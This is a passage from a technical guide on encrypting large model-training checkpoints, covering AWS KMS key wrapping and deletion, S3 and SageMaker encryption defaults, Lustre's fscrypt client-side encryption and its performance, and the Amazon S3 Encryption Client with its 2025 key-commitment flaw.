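Rewrapping encrypts an existing data key under a different wrapping key. The customer sends the wrapped key in a ReEncrypt request, and AWS KMS unwraps it and wraps it again without returning the plain key. In the running example, this takes 1,024 calls and replaces 171 kB of wrapped keys, while the 14 TB of ciphertext stays unchanged. Rewrapping is useful when a checkpoint needs different access rules from the rest of its run.

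Neither operation changes the data key, so neither helps once that key has leaked. Anyone who has the data key and a copy of the ciphertext can decrypt the shard without contacting AWS KMS. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, the remedy is to encrypt the data again under new data keys. The team must also delete the old ciphertext from every replica and backup, though none of this protects a copy that a thief has already taken.

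### Destroying checkpoints by deleting a key

Large storage systems accumulate replicas, snapshots and backups, so a team that wants to destroy a checkpoint may not be able to find every copy of it. If those copies contain only wrapped data keys, deleting the wrapping key makes them all unreadable at once.

To delete a key in AWS KMS, the customer schedules the deletion with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), and the actual deletion can come up to 24 hours after that period ends. Nobody can use the key while deletion is pending, so the checkpoints become unreadable almost at once. The loss becomes permanent only when the key is deleted, at least a week later, because until then an authorised person can cancel the deletion and restore access.

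Deleting a KMS key makes everything encrypted under it unrecoverable, so a team that plans to destroy its runs separately needs a KMS key for each run. To keep the final checkpoint and destroy the intermediate ones, the team can first rewrap the final checkpoint's data keys under another KMS key. AWS KMS doesn't record how many data keys a KMS key has wrapped. To judge whether a key is still needed, customers can check the audit log, use the newer GetKeyLastUsage call to get the date of last use, and set an alarm for attempts to use the key during the waiting period before deletion. AWS advises customers who are still unsure to disable the key instead, which is reversible.

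Deleting a KMS key does not affect plaintext data keys already in memory. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk that keeps working after its KMS key becomes unusable, because the server's hardware still holds the data key. If someone detaches the disk, however, they cannot attach it again. A training job with a cached data key would likewise keep saving checkpoints, but nobody could load them after the job exited.

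Copies of the wrapping key can also survive deletion. In a custom key store, backups of the customer's hardware may still contain the deleted key. If AWS KMS was using a key held outside AWS, the customer has to destroy that key separately.

### When the storage service does the wrapping

Amazon S3 can carry out the same procedure itself with an option called SSE-KMS (server-side encryption with AWS KMS keys). When a training process uploads a shard, S3 requests a data key from KMS, encrypts the shard and stores the wrapped key with it. When someone downloads the shard, S3 has KMS unwrap the key, then decrypts the data and returns plaintext. Anyone downloading the shard needs permission to use the KMS key as well as permission to read the bucket, and S3's calls to KMS count towards the customer's quota. Changing an object's key takes more work than rewrapping a data key, because S3 has to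 rewrite the whole object.

By default, S3 calls AWS KMS for every object. S3 Bucket Keys can cut the cost of these requests by up to 99%, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. With this feature, S3 obtains a key for the bucket, keeps it for a limited time and uses it to create the data keys for individual objects. S3 fetches the bucket's key at least once for each requester, so that each requester appears in the log.

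Bucket-level keys also give administrators less control. The log has fewer entries, and they name the bucket instead of the object. KMS does not recheck its key's access policy when a request uses an existing bucket-level key, so someone may still be able to read data for a while after an administrator withdraws their permission.

Oracle recommends its version of bucket keys for AI pipelines that repeatedly load checkpoints, but notes that a separate key for each object gives the greatest isolation. For a checkpoint stored as 1,024 large objects, that isolation seems more important than reducing calls to the key service. Bucket-level keys make more sense for training data in millions of small files.

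Managed training services usually rely on this kind of encryption. By default, Amazon SageMaker, which runs training jobs on machines that AWS sets up, encrypts stored data using keys the customer does not control.

| Data in SageMaker | Default encryption | Can the customer choose a KMS key? |
|---|---|---|
| Training job output in ordinary S3 storage | Server-side, under a key that AWS manages | Yes |
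| Training job output in S3 Express One Zone | Server-side, under S3's own keys | No |
| Storage volume attached to a training job | A temporary key | Yes |
| Drives inside the training machine | A hardware module | No |
| System volume of a HyperPod cluster | A key that AWS owns | Yes |
| Checkpoints of multi-turn reinforcement learning jobs | Server-side, under a key that AWS owns | Yes |

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the first row. *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption* lists the default as SSE-S3, in which S3 manages the keys without AWS KMS. *OutputDataConfig* and *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints* list it as SSE-KMS under the account's default key for S3. A team can find out which applies by checking the encryption setting of a stored object. Either way, the team can't edit the default key's access policy.

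S3 Express One Zone is a faster storage class that AWS re:Post's *Choosing an S3 connector for ML training with S3 Express One Zone* recommends for distributed checkpoints because writes complete in under 10 milliseconds. But a team that has SageMaker write its output there cannot choose the encryption key.

HyperPod is SageMaker's service for long-running clusters. Customers could not use their own keys for its volumes until August 2025, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes* (2025). As of January 2026, the feature still did not support encryption context, and customers had to create a new group of machines to switch to another key (AWS, 2026).

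AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes how the reinforcement learning service offers more control. If the customer supplies a key, SageMaker puts the job's identifier in the encryption context, does not cache data keys, and ends its access to the key when the job ends. A later job that resumes from the checkpoint gets a separate decrypt-only permission. But S3 still encrypts the checkpoints after receiving them.

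### RSA or symmetric wrapping keys

The wrapping key described so far is symmetric, and AWS KMS does both the wrapping and the unwrapping. With RSA, a public key wraps data keys and a private key unwraps them. Training nodes could use the public key to wrap data keys themselves, without calling the key service at each save, and they could not use it to open older checkpoints. A symmetric KMS key can separate writing from reading in much the same way if the writing job has permission for GenerateDataKey but not for Decrypt.

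RSA keys are also less convenient in AWS KMS. They don't work with GenerateDataKey, encryption context or automatic rotation. Their quota is 1,000 requests per second, slightly too few to unwrap 1,024 shard keys in one second. If someone deletes the private key, nodes with the public key will get no error message and will keep writing checkpoints that nobody can open.

The mathematical strength of the wrapping key matters more for a checkpoint that must stay secret for years, because a thief who copies the ciphertext and the wrapped data keys today can wait for a way to break the wrapping key. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor the large number in its public key. The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, from September 2026, reports that engineers using AI coding agents reached 862 bits and then 896 bits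 within 16 days. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the 896-bit record, said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets.

The RSA keys in AWS KMS have at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit number with the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, is usually estimated to take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. More GPUs will not make this feasible, but a better method might, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, published by The Record in December 2026, reports that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster move to post-quantum methods, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

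ML-KEM, a NIST standard, is the main post-quantum replacement for RSA in this role. It is based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some related lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said on December 3 that it remains confident in its standards.

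The security of a 256-bit AES wrapping key doesn't depend on the difficulty of factoring or lattice problems. Grover's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for searching through keys, would need about 2^128 steps to find the key. That makes a symmetric key the safer choice for long-lived checkpoints. A team that has used RSA can rewrap its data keys under a symmetric key, but this doesn't protect copies that have already been stolen.

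The connection to the key service also needs protection against quantum computers. AWS KMS sends the plain data key to the training node over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. TLS connections often use elliptic-curve methods to establish their keys, and a large quantum computer could break those methods. Someone who records the traffic now could later recover the data key without attacking the wrapping key. AWS can add another layer of encryption when it delivers a data key to a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment, but that layer uses RSA, which a large quantum computer could also break. A post-quantum key exchange on the TLS connection protects the data key in both cases.

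## Lustre's client-side encryption

Lustre can encrypt checkpoints and manage their data keys in the training node's operating system, whereas the file formats described above leave both jobs to the training program. The training framework writes ordinary files, and the storage servers receive ciphertext. In published tests, encryption slowed large writes by 5 to 20%, depending on the version of the client's encryption code. However, Lustre does not detect changes to the ciphertext, and backup programs can't yet copy encrypted files without the key.

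### Lustre and fscrypt

A Lustre file system has three main kinds of machine. Metadata servers hold the directories, names and permissions. Object storage servers hold the contents of files, often with one large file spread over several servers. Clients, here the training nodes, read and write the files. A client gets the location of a file's pieces from a metadata server and then exchanges data directly with the object storage servers, so adding object storage servers adds bandwidth. *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) lists xAI and NVIDIA among Lustre's users and describes systems with hundreds of object storage servers and tens of thousands of clients.

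Lustre encrypts files with fscrypt, a Linux kernel library for file system encryption. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, ext4, F2FS, UBIFS and CephFS also use it. fscrypt works on directory trees, so one file system can hold encrypted and unencrypted directories, with different keys for different projects. A user marks an empty directory as encrypted, and the client then encrypts every file created below it. fscrypt can't encrypt existing files in place, so users have to copy them into the encrypted directory. The old plaintext may remain recoverable from free space on the drives.

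Lustre 2.14 introduced encryption of file contents, and Lustre 2.15 added encryption of file names. Lustre needed functions that fscrypt, the kernel's encryption library, gained only in Linux 5.4, while common server distributions still had older kernels. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2020) explains that the developers therefore put a copy of fscrypt, renamed llcrypt, into Lustre itself. (Buisson wrote the patches for the feature at Whamcloud, a company that develops Lustre.) A client can use either fscrypt or llcrypt, and the choice affects the client's speed.

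### How a write becomes ciphertext

When a training process saves a shard in the ordinary way, the client handles it as follows:

1. The kernel copies the data into its page cache, the part of host memory that buffers files. A page is usually 4 KiB, and its contents are still plaintext.
2. The client gathers pages into a request to an object storage server.
3. Just before adding a page to the request, the client encrypts it into a temporary page, called a bounce page.
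4. It sends the bounce pages, and the server stores the ciphertext without needing a key.
5. It releases the bounce pages once the transfer is complete.

The client can't encrypt a cached page in place, because programs on the node may still read it and expect plaintext. Buisson's write-path patch for *lustre* (2020) gives this as the reason for the bounce pages. Reads don't need them, because the ciphertext arrives in a page that no program can see until the client has decrypted it in place.

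A 13.7 GB shard contains 3.3 million pages. At the running example's 7.8 GB/s, each writing node would encrypt 1.9 million pages per second. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2019) describes a design in which the client encrypts the pages of a request one after another, so it uses several processor cores only when several requests are in progress. This design should work better for a node saving eight large shards at once than for a single process writing one file.

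### AES-XTS and the missing tag

By default, fscrypt encrypts file contents with AES-256-XTS, a mode designed for storage. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so an encrypted 4,096-byte block still fits in a 4,096-byte block on disk. XTS uses two AES keys, K₁ and K₂. For the 16-byte piece at position j in block i of a file, it computes

T = AES(K₂, i) · α^j

C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

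where α is a fixed element of a finite field with 2^128 elements. The mask T depends on the position, so identical weights in two places produce different ciphertext. The block number i serves as the nonce.

When a program overwrites a file, the Lustre client encrypts each block again with the same key and block number. With AES-GCM, this would reveal the XOR of the old and new contents. With XTS, someone who copies the storage before and after the save learns only which 16-byte pieces stayed the same. They might be able to tell which layers a fine-tuning run had frozen, for example, but not what the weights are. Saving every checkpoint to new files prevents this, because each new file gets its own key.

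XTS produces no authentication tag. According to the Linux kernel documentation, fscrypt does not support authenticated modes because the ciphertext would be longer than the plaintext. The tags would add only 16 bytes per block, or 55 GB for a 14 TB checkpoint, but they would not fit in the blocks they protect. The file system would have to store them elsewhere and update each tag together with its data. Otherwise, a crash between the two writes would make a genuine block look forged.

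An intruder who controls a storage server can exploit the lack of a tag in several ways, even without the key:

- Changing one bit of ciphertext turns a whole 16-byte piece into random data when a client decrypts it. The intruder can't choose the result, but four random 32-bit weights, some of them perhaps enormous, could be enough to ruin a run.
- Old ciphertext still decrypts if the intruder puts it back in the same place in the same file.
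- Two complete shard files under the same master key can trade places, as long as the intruder moves each file's encryption attributes with it.

Planting a malicious pickle file is harder. The client refuses to open an unencrypted file inside an encrypted directory, and without the key the intruder can't produce ciphertext that decrypts to a working program. They could still replace the top directory with an unencrypted one, and a job that doesn't check for this would then load their files and save its own checkpoints as plaintext. The kernel documentation describes the protection against such downgrades as limited and recommends checking the top-level encryption policies before use. A job script can check the policy by running `fscrypt status` on the checkpoint directory and comparing the result with a policy identifier kept outside Lustre.

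The training program could detect the other changes by computing a keyed checksum over each chunk and its run, step and shard numbers, much as CRIUsec does for its pieces of memory. This adds another pass over the data. It also requires modifying the training program, which Lustre's encryption otherwise avoids.

### From the master key to a file key

Each encrypted directory tree has a master key, which the kernel on every node needs before it can read or create files there. The metadata and storage servers never receive it. When a process creates a file, the client draws a random 16-byte value and computes

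file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, "fscrypt\0" ‖ context byte ‖ file nonce)

The context byte separates file keys from other keys that fscrypt derives from the same master key. The file nonce is an input to the key derivation and, despite its name, not to the cipher. The client sends the nonce and an identifier for the master key to the metadata server in the request that creates the file, and the server stores both in a hidden attribute. Any node with the master key can then derive the file key again.

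The file key is the data key in this scheme. If it leaks, only one shard is exposed, but a leaked master key exposes every checkpoint in the directory tree, which may be a whole training run. fscrypt cannot rotate a master key, so to replace one, the team has to copy all the files into a new directory, which encrypts them again.

AES-256-XTS uses two AES keys totalling 64 bytes, which HKDF can derive from a shorter master key. The kernel's current documentation requires a master key of at least 32 bytes, but Buisson's documentation patch for *lustre* (2020) specifies 64, so a 64-byte master key meets both requirements.

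### Setting up a checkpoint directory

A command-line tool, also called fscrypt, manages the master keys. The basic commands are:

```
fscrypt setup   /mnt/lustre
fscrypt encrypt /mnt/lustre/checkpoints
fscrypt unlock  /mnt/lustre/checkpoints
fscrypt lock    /mnt/lustre/checkpoints
```

An administrator runs the first command once for the file system. The second creates a master key and applies it to an empty directory. The third loads the master key into the local node's kernel, and the fourth unloads it.

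The tool stores the master key wrapped by a "protector", which can be a passphrase, a raw key or a user's login password. Several protectors can unlock the same directory. Changing a passphrase therefore rewraps the master key without re-encrypting the files. The University of Tübingen uses this system on its Lustre cluster, where users can apply a shared encryption policy to several folders.

A key service is not among the protectors that Buisson lists, so a training team would have to connect one with a script of its own. With AWS KMS, it could work like this:

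1. When setting up the run's directory, the script requests a data key from AWS KMS, uses the plain key as the raw-key protector and saves the wrapped copy with the job's configuration.
2. When the job starts, each node sends the wrapped copy to AWS KMS in a Decrypt request, with the run's identifier as the encryption context.
3. The node passes the plain key to `fscrypt unlock` and then erases its own copy.

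In the running example, this makes 2,048 calls each time the job starts, about a fifth of the smallest AWS KMS quota if they all arrive in the same second. Saving a checkpoint then requires no calls, but the log becomes much less detailed. It records that a node unlocked the run, but not which steps or shards the node read afterwards.

While the directory is unlocked, only ordinary file permissions can keep other users of the node from reading its contents, and administrators with root access can read everything regardless. When the job ends, it should stop every process that still has a checkpoint open, because the kernel keeps the keys of open files, and then run `fscrypt lock`. Locking frees the memory that held decrypted data but does not overwrite it. An administrator can make Linux overwrite freed memory by setting the boot option `init_on_free=1`, which slows the system somewhat.

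### What stays readable without the key

Buisson (2022), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, lists file sizes, permissions, timestamps and extended attributes among what Lustre leaves in clear text. The existence and position of holes, stretches of zeros that take up no disk space, also remain visible.

With fscrypt's default mode for encrypting names, two names in the same directory that share their first 16 characters also begin the same way once encrypted. Checkpoint files often have long common prefixes, such as a model's name, so an observer could tell which files belong to the same series. In directories created with Lustre 2.14, even new files have unencrypted names, and this doesn't change after an upgrade. To encrypt the names, users have to copy the files into a directory created with 2.15 or later.

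A node without the master key can't open an encrypted file, but it can list the directory, where file names appear encoded, and delete files. An intruder with a training user's account could therefore destroy all the run's checkpoints without being able to read them. Buisson stresses that client encryption is not an access control mechanism.

### Buisson's speed tests

In early tests in 2020, Buisson compared two modified clients on a 48-core machine. The client that encrypted data without allocating bounce pages lost 10% of its bandwidth, while the one that allocated bounce pages but did no encryption lost 30%. Requesting and releasing millions of small pieces of memory evidently took longer than running AES over them. Buisson therefore had the client take bounce pages from a pool that Lustre already maintained, so that it could reuse them.

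The 2022 tests used one client with a 20-core Intel processor at 2.1 GHz, 192 GB of memory and a 100 Gb/s InfiniBand adapter. The storage system had 20 NVMe drives, and both sides ran a release candidate of Lustre 2.15. Buisson reports these losses compared with unencrypted files:

| Operation | Initial benchmarks | Later test, ordinary code | Later test, pooled bounce pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes of 1 MB or more | 30–35% | 20% | 5–10% |
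| Small writes | Not given | Not given | 15% |
| Reads | 20–25% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Creating, examining and deleting files | Not given | 5% | 5% |

The initial benchmarks measured sequential reads and writes. Pooling helps only with writes, which is consistent with reads not using bounce pages. The slides do not explain why even the ordinary code did better in the later comparison.

The large-write row matters most for checkpoints. A 100 Gb/s link carries at most 12.5 GB/s. If a client could saturate the link without encryption, a 20% loss would leave 10 GB/s, still above the 7.8 GB/s each writing node needs in the running example. A client that was slower before encryption would have little margin.

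Pooling worked only with Lustre's embedded copy of fscrypt. The kernel's version would first need a change to its programming interface, which Buisson planned to propose. A year later, Buisson (2023), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, gave the same performance figures and did not report that the interface had changed. The Lustre roadmaps of 2025 and 2026 do not mention the change either. A site that has not measured its own clients should probably expect the 20% loss on any client that uses the kernel's fscrypt.

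There also seem to be no published tests of encryption on clients with 400 Gb/s networking. Lustre supports nodes with several such adapters, according to Dilger. Vef, Farrell and Qian (2026), in *Status of Lustre's Hybrid I/O*, measured 67 GiB/s (72 GB/s) from one client writing unencrypted data. That is almost six times what the network link in Buisson's tests could carry, so the percentages from 2022 may not apply. Much of the recent speed-up comes from spending less processor time on cached pages, but fscrypt still has to encrypt every 4 KiB block. Encryption could therefore take a larger share of the time on a fast client, unless the node has enough idle cores to encrypt in parallel.

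### Direct I/O and GPUDirect Storage

Direct I/O transfers data between a program's memory and storage, bypassing the page cache. It suits checkpoints because they are large and the node rarely reads them back soon after writing them. In tests by Vef and colleagues, a single stream of large writes reached 19.6 GiB/s with direct I/O and 1.2 GiB/s through the page cache.

Lustre has supported direct I/O on encrypted files since version 2.14. The documentation that Buisson posted in June 2020 warned that direct I/O did not work on these files and would fall back to buffered I/O. Buisson's direct I/O patch for *lustre* (2020), from November of that year, added the support and deleted the warning. The warning still applies to fscrypt on most other file systems, where direct I/O requires a separate feature called inline encryption. This may be why it still circulates.

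fscrypt needs a block's number for XTS and normally gets it from the page's position in the page cache. Pages used for direct I/O have no position there, so Lustre temporarily labels them with the right file and position, encrypts or decrypts them, and removes the labels when the transfer ends. A direct write still needs bounce pages because the program's own copy of the data must stay unencrypted.

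Since version 2.17, Lustre has also switched to direct I/O automatically for writes of 2 MiB or more and reads of 8 MiB or more. Training frameworks that write in large pieces get the faster path without code changes. Vef and colleagues do not discuss encrypted files, so a team should test whether its encrypted checkpoints also benefit. Each process in the running example must write 0.98 GB/s, which the buffered path's 1.2 GiB/s (1.3 GB/s) would only just cover after a 20% loss.

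NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data between storage and GPU memory without passing through host memory. NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* says these transfers require direct I/O and claims at least twice the peak bandwidth of the route through the processor on some systems. Direct I/O support alone does not make GPUDirect Storage work with fscrypt, because the processor encrypts the data and puts the result in bounce pages in host memory. Data sent straight from the GPU to the network would leave the node as plaintext.

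NVIDIA's cuFile library, which programs use for these transfers, can fall back to ordinary reads and writes through host memory. NVIDIA's *cuFile Compatibility Mode* describes this as the default when the library detects that a file can't use GPUDirect Storage, but it doesn't cover encrypted Lustre files specifically. Before relying on the fallback, a team could write a recognisable pattern to an encrypted test file through cuFile and check whether it appears in the raw data on a storage server.

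This restriction slows saving very little, because the data usually passes through host memory anyway. It may slow loading more, since GPUDirect Storage would otherwise let each node read its shards directly into the GPUs at a restart.

### Backups and compression

Administrators of large file systems usually want to back up users' files without having their keys. fscrypt prevents this by refusing to open an encrypted file on a node that lacks the key. Buisson argues that the restriction adds no security, since the ciphertext is useless without the key. Removing it still takes some work, because a backup must contain three things that fscrypt does not normally show:

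- the exact length of the plaintext, because the stored ciphertext fills whole blocks
- the hidden attribute with the file nonce
- the raw encrypted name, which fscrypt shortens in listings if it is long

A proposal sent to the fscrypt developers in February 2023, *Backup/restore of fscrypt files and directories*, would make all three available in a special attribute that tools such as tar could save alongside the ciphertext. When restoring a file, tar would create it without a name, write the ciphertext and the attribute, and then link it into its directory under the encrypted name. According to Buisson, the fscrypt developers focus on Android and ChromeOS, which back up plaintext or encrypt it again under another key. They wanted a solution that covered every encryption mode and file type, while the Lustre developers preferred to start with ordinary files and directories.

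Whamcloud built a prototype for Lustre's own servers under the tracking number LU-16374. In September 2025, Dilger's *Lustre 2.17 and Beyond* appeared to schedule it for version 2.18, but by April 2026 Dilger's roadmap had apparently moved it to 2.19. Administrators can already migrate or mirror encrypted files within one Lustre file system without the key.

Until Lustre supports keyless backup, copying a checkpoint from it to another storage system requires a node with the master key. That node reads plaintext and must encrypt it again before sending it, or the second system will receive the model unprotected. If the training process encrypts the shards itself, any backup program can copy them as ordinary files without the key.

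Both roadmaps list client-side compression (LU-10026) under version 2.18. The client will compress each request in chunks of 64 KiB to 4 MiB or more before sending it, with a choice of algorithms such as lz4 and zstd. File systems that combine compression with fscrypt compress the data first, but Dilger does not describe how the two will work together in Lustre. The 2026 roadmap also lists a read cache for version 2.18. The cache will use the training nodes' local drives and keep encrypted files encrypted, so it will not leave plaintext copies on those drives after a restart.

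### CephFS, Storage Scale and managed Lustre

CephFS, the file system of the open-source Ceph project, also uses fscrypt, so it derives keys the same way and also lacks authentication, but it handles direct I/O differently. With Layton's patch for *ceph* (2022), which Linux 6.6 includes, encrypted files skip the direct path and use synchronous reads and writes. According to Ceph, a second CephFS client, which runs outside the kernel, supports AES-256-XTS for file contents and needs a modified fscrypt tool. IBM Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, has its own system. The node that writes a file encrypts it under a separate key, which it wraps under a master key from an external key server. This is closer to the envelope encryption described earlier, and it saves a team from writing its own connection to a key service. Its backups work in the opposite way to Lustre's. IBM's *Encryption and backup/restore*,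 from an older release, warns that backup programs receive all data in clear text, so the backup system has to encrypt it again.

It is unclear whether managed Lustre services, such as Amazon FSx for Lustre, support fscrypt directories. These services encrypt their drives on the server side. Client-side encryption needs Lustre versions that support it on both the training nodes and the servers, and customers of a managed service control only the nodes. A team that wants client-side encryption should ask the provider to confirm support and try the setup commands on a test file system before planning a training run that depends on it.

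## Amazon's client-side encryption library for S3

Programs usually save checkpoints to Amazon S3 through web requests, so the training node has no file system to encrypt them on the way, as it does with Lustre. The Amazon S3 Encryption Client, a library from AWS, replaces a program's ordinary S3 client and encrypts each object (S3's equivalent of a file) before uploading it. The library handles data keys, nonces and tags, but it treats each object as a single AES-GCM message, so a 13.7 GB shard can be slow to upload and takes a lot of memory to verify on download. AWS's checkpoint connector for PyTorch also can't use the library directly.

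### What the library adds to an upload

AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* describes envelope encryption with a new 256-bit data key for each object. The library encrypts the object with the data key using AES-GCM, then uploads it with the wrapped (encrypted) data key. By default, the wrapped key goes into the object's metadata, short text fields that S3 stores with each object. If the wrapping key is in AWS KMS, each upload or download requires one request to KMS. The Java version also accepts AES or RSA wrapping keys that the customer holds, but the Go and Python versions work only with AWS KMS.

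A program that uses AWS KMS can attach an encryption context to each object, so that swapped shards fail to decrypt. The library stores the context in the object's metadata, where anyone who can read the object can see it.

The library can also store the wrapped key in a separate object called an instruction file, which has the encrypted object's name plus ".instruction". This makes rewrapping easier because S3 doesn't allow edits to an existing object's metadata. Replacing a wrapped key stored there means writing the whole object again, which is 14 TB for a full checkpoint. With instruction files, a team replaces only 1,024 small objects. AWS's *Class S3EncryptionClient* describes a Java call that does this and can also create a second instruction file for a partner under the partner's public key. But separate instruction files led to the vulnerabilities that AWS disclosed in December 2025.

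### Uploading parts in order

An ordinary S3 client can split a large object into parts and upload several at once, and AWS recommends these multipart uploads for objects of 100 MB or more. With the Encryption Client's low-level call for uploading parts, a program must upload them one at a time and in order because, according to AWS, encrypting each block requires context from the previous one.

AES-GCM itself does not require this, because the mask for each block depends only on the key, the nonce and the block's number. AWS's explanation would be correct for AES-CBC, an older mode that the library can still decrypt, in which each block depends on the ciphertext before it.

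The tag covers the whole object, but several threads can share that work too. Suppose one part contains blocks X₁ to X_k, and the other contains the rest, up to X_m. Two threads can compute

A = X₁·H^k ⊕ … ⊕ X_k·H

B = X_(k+1)·H^(m−k) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H

and the sum for the whole object is then S = A·H^(m−k) ⊕ B. Joining the two takes a few dozen multiplications, even for the 854 million blocks of a shard. The restriction probably comes from the way the library is programmed. It passes the object through one cipher routine, which keeps the block counter and the unfinished tag in memory between parts. The program has to mark the last part so that the library can finish the tag.

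A common planning figure for S3 is about 90 MB/s per connection. At that rate, a 13.7 GB shard takes 152 seconds to upload one part at a time, whereas the running example allows 14 seconds. All 1,024 processes together would write 92 GB/s, which is less than a tenth of what the example's storage accepts but within the 50 to 200 GB/s that Lockwood measured in production. A job that saves in the background every half hour could tolerate a 152-second upload, but one that saves every few minutes would have little time to spare.

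To avoid this, each process can save its shard as several smaller objects and upload them at the same time. Each object is encrypted separately with its own key, so the order of the objects no longer matters.

| Objects per shard | Size of each | Time to upload the shard at 90 MB/s per connection | Key requests per save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 GB | 152 s | 1,024 |
| 4 | 3.4 GB | 38 s | 4,096 |
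| 11 | 1.2 GB | 14 s | 11,264 |
| 16 | 854 MB | 9.5 s, or 14 s at the storage system's limit | 16,384 |

With 11 or more objects per shard, a save makes more than 10,000 key requests, and the lowest default quota in AWS KMS is 10,000 per second. The processes can stay under it by staggering the start of their uploads over a few seconds. PyTorch's distributed checkpoint writer can already split a process's tensors among several files, one for each writing thread, so the training code needs little change.

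### High-level uploads and the Python client

The Java library also has a high-level upload that handles the parts automatically. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Java examples*, it encrypts the object locally and then uses another AWS client for the multipart upload. This high-level upload is off by default, and a program turns it on with `enableMultipartPutObject`. AWS's *Class MultipartConfiguration* lists settings for the number of connections, part size and the disk space the parts may use. According to AWS's *Class MultiFileOutputStream*, the parts go into temporary files, and writing pauses if the disk space runs out.

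This route therefore seems to share only half of the limit, because the library still encrypts the object from beginning to end but can upload finished parts over several connections. The speed then depends on how fast one thread can encrypt and write to the local disk. If all eight processes on a node save this way, up to 109 GB passes through the temporary files at each save.

Other software may not offer this option. Apache Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, has used the Java library since 2021. Hadoop's *Working with Encrypted S3 Data* warns that an older version can encrypt and upload only one block at a time.

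Python matters more for training, and AWS's Python version is new. PyPI (2026) lists May 26 as the release date of version 4.0.0. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Python examples* describes two high-level calls, `upload_file` and `upload_fileobj`, which split a large file into parts of 8 MB by default, encrypt each part and upload it. AWS does not specify whether the parts upload in parallel. A team can find out by timing one 13.7 GB upload against 16 simultaneous uploads of 854 MB. Splitting the shard this way allows parallel uploads even if the library sends the parts of each file one at a time.

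### Verifying a shard on download

Each object has only one tag, so the library can't verify a shard before the last byte arrives. According to AWS's *Supported encryption algorithms*, the default on download is buffered decryption, which holds the object in memory and releases the plaintext only if the tag is correct.

The Java version buffers objects of up to 64 MiB by default and returns an error for anything larger. Programs can raise this limit to 64 GB. The Go version accepts up to 63 GiB, and the Python version buffers objects of any size unless the program turns buffering off. A process loading one unsplit shard needs at least 13.7 GB of buffer, so a node with eight such processes needs at least 109 GB. Both figures could be up to twice as high while the ciphertext and plaintext are both in memory.

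| Way of reading | When the program gets the plaintext | Buffer for one shard | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffered | After the tag check | 13.7 GB or more | Full |
| Delayed authentication | As the data arrives | Small | Only if the program waits for the final check |
| Ranged read | As soon as the range arrives | Depends on the range | None |

Delayed authentication is available in Java and Python. A program that uses it must read the object to the end and discard everything if the final check fails. This can be safe for plain tensor data as long as no process starts training until every shard has passed. The job can copy weights to the accelerators as they arrive.

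Delayed authentication is dangerous with pickle files. Much of a pickle file's structure is predictable, so an intruder who can write to the bucket could flip chosen bits to turn known bytes into malicious instructions. If the loader passes data to pickle as it arrives, those instructions could run before the tag check fails.

A ranged read fetches only some bytes of an object, such as one tensor from a large shard. The Java library can decrypt those bytes because it can compute the right counter for any position, but it cannot check the tag. AWS therefore requires programs to turn on the `enableLegacyUnauthenticatedModes` setting first. The Python library does not support ranged reads.

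Smaller objects help here too. If a process saves its shard as 204 objects of up to 64 MiB, it can verify each one separately and fetch only those it needs. With 16 downloads at a time in each process, the buffers on a node shrink from 109 GB to 8.6 GB. But each save then makes 208,896 key requests, so objects of several hundred megabytes are probably a better compromise.

### One ciphertext, two keys

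AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (bulletin AWS-2025-032, December 17, 2025) lists six vulnerabilities, one each for the Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby versions of the library. All six affect programs that keep wrapped keys in instruction files. An intruder could replace the wrapped key with another, and the unchanged object would then decrypt to different data and still pass the authentication tag check.

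This is possible because AES-GCM doesn't tie a ciphertext to one key. Decrypting with any key produces some output, and only the tag shows whether the key was right. Take two keys with hash keys H and H′ and tag masks M and M′, where M is AES(K, nonce‖1). Both keys give the same tag if

X₁·(H^m ⊕ H′^m) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·(H ⊕ H′) = M ⊕ M′

Someone who knows both keys can choose all but one block of ciphertext and solve this equation for the remaining block, which decrypts to noise under both keys. Any other block can decrypt to chosen contents under one key but will be noise under the other, so the file format must let the loader skip the noise.

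According to OSV's *GHSA-x44p-gvrj-pj2r* (2025), a public advisory on the Java version, an attacker needs a second wrapped key that decrypts the object to the data they want, and permission to replace the instruction file. If the wrapping key is RSA, anyone with the public key can wrap a key of their choice. With AWS KMS, the attacker needs permission to encrypt under the KMS key.

The harder requirement is finding another key that decrypts the checkpoint to useful data. An honest process encrypts a checkpoint under one key, and almost any other key decrypts it to noise. AWS notes that it is sometimes feasible to find a key that turns a few bytes into something intelligible, but nobody could produce a working set of weights this way. An outsider could at most ruin the shard, and could do that more simply by overwriting the instruction file with garbage. Overwriting the file also destroys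 the wrapped key unless the team has a backup or has turned on S3 versioning.

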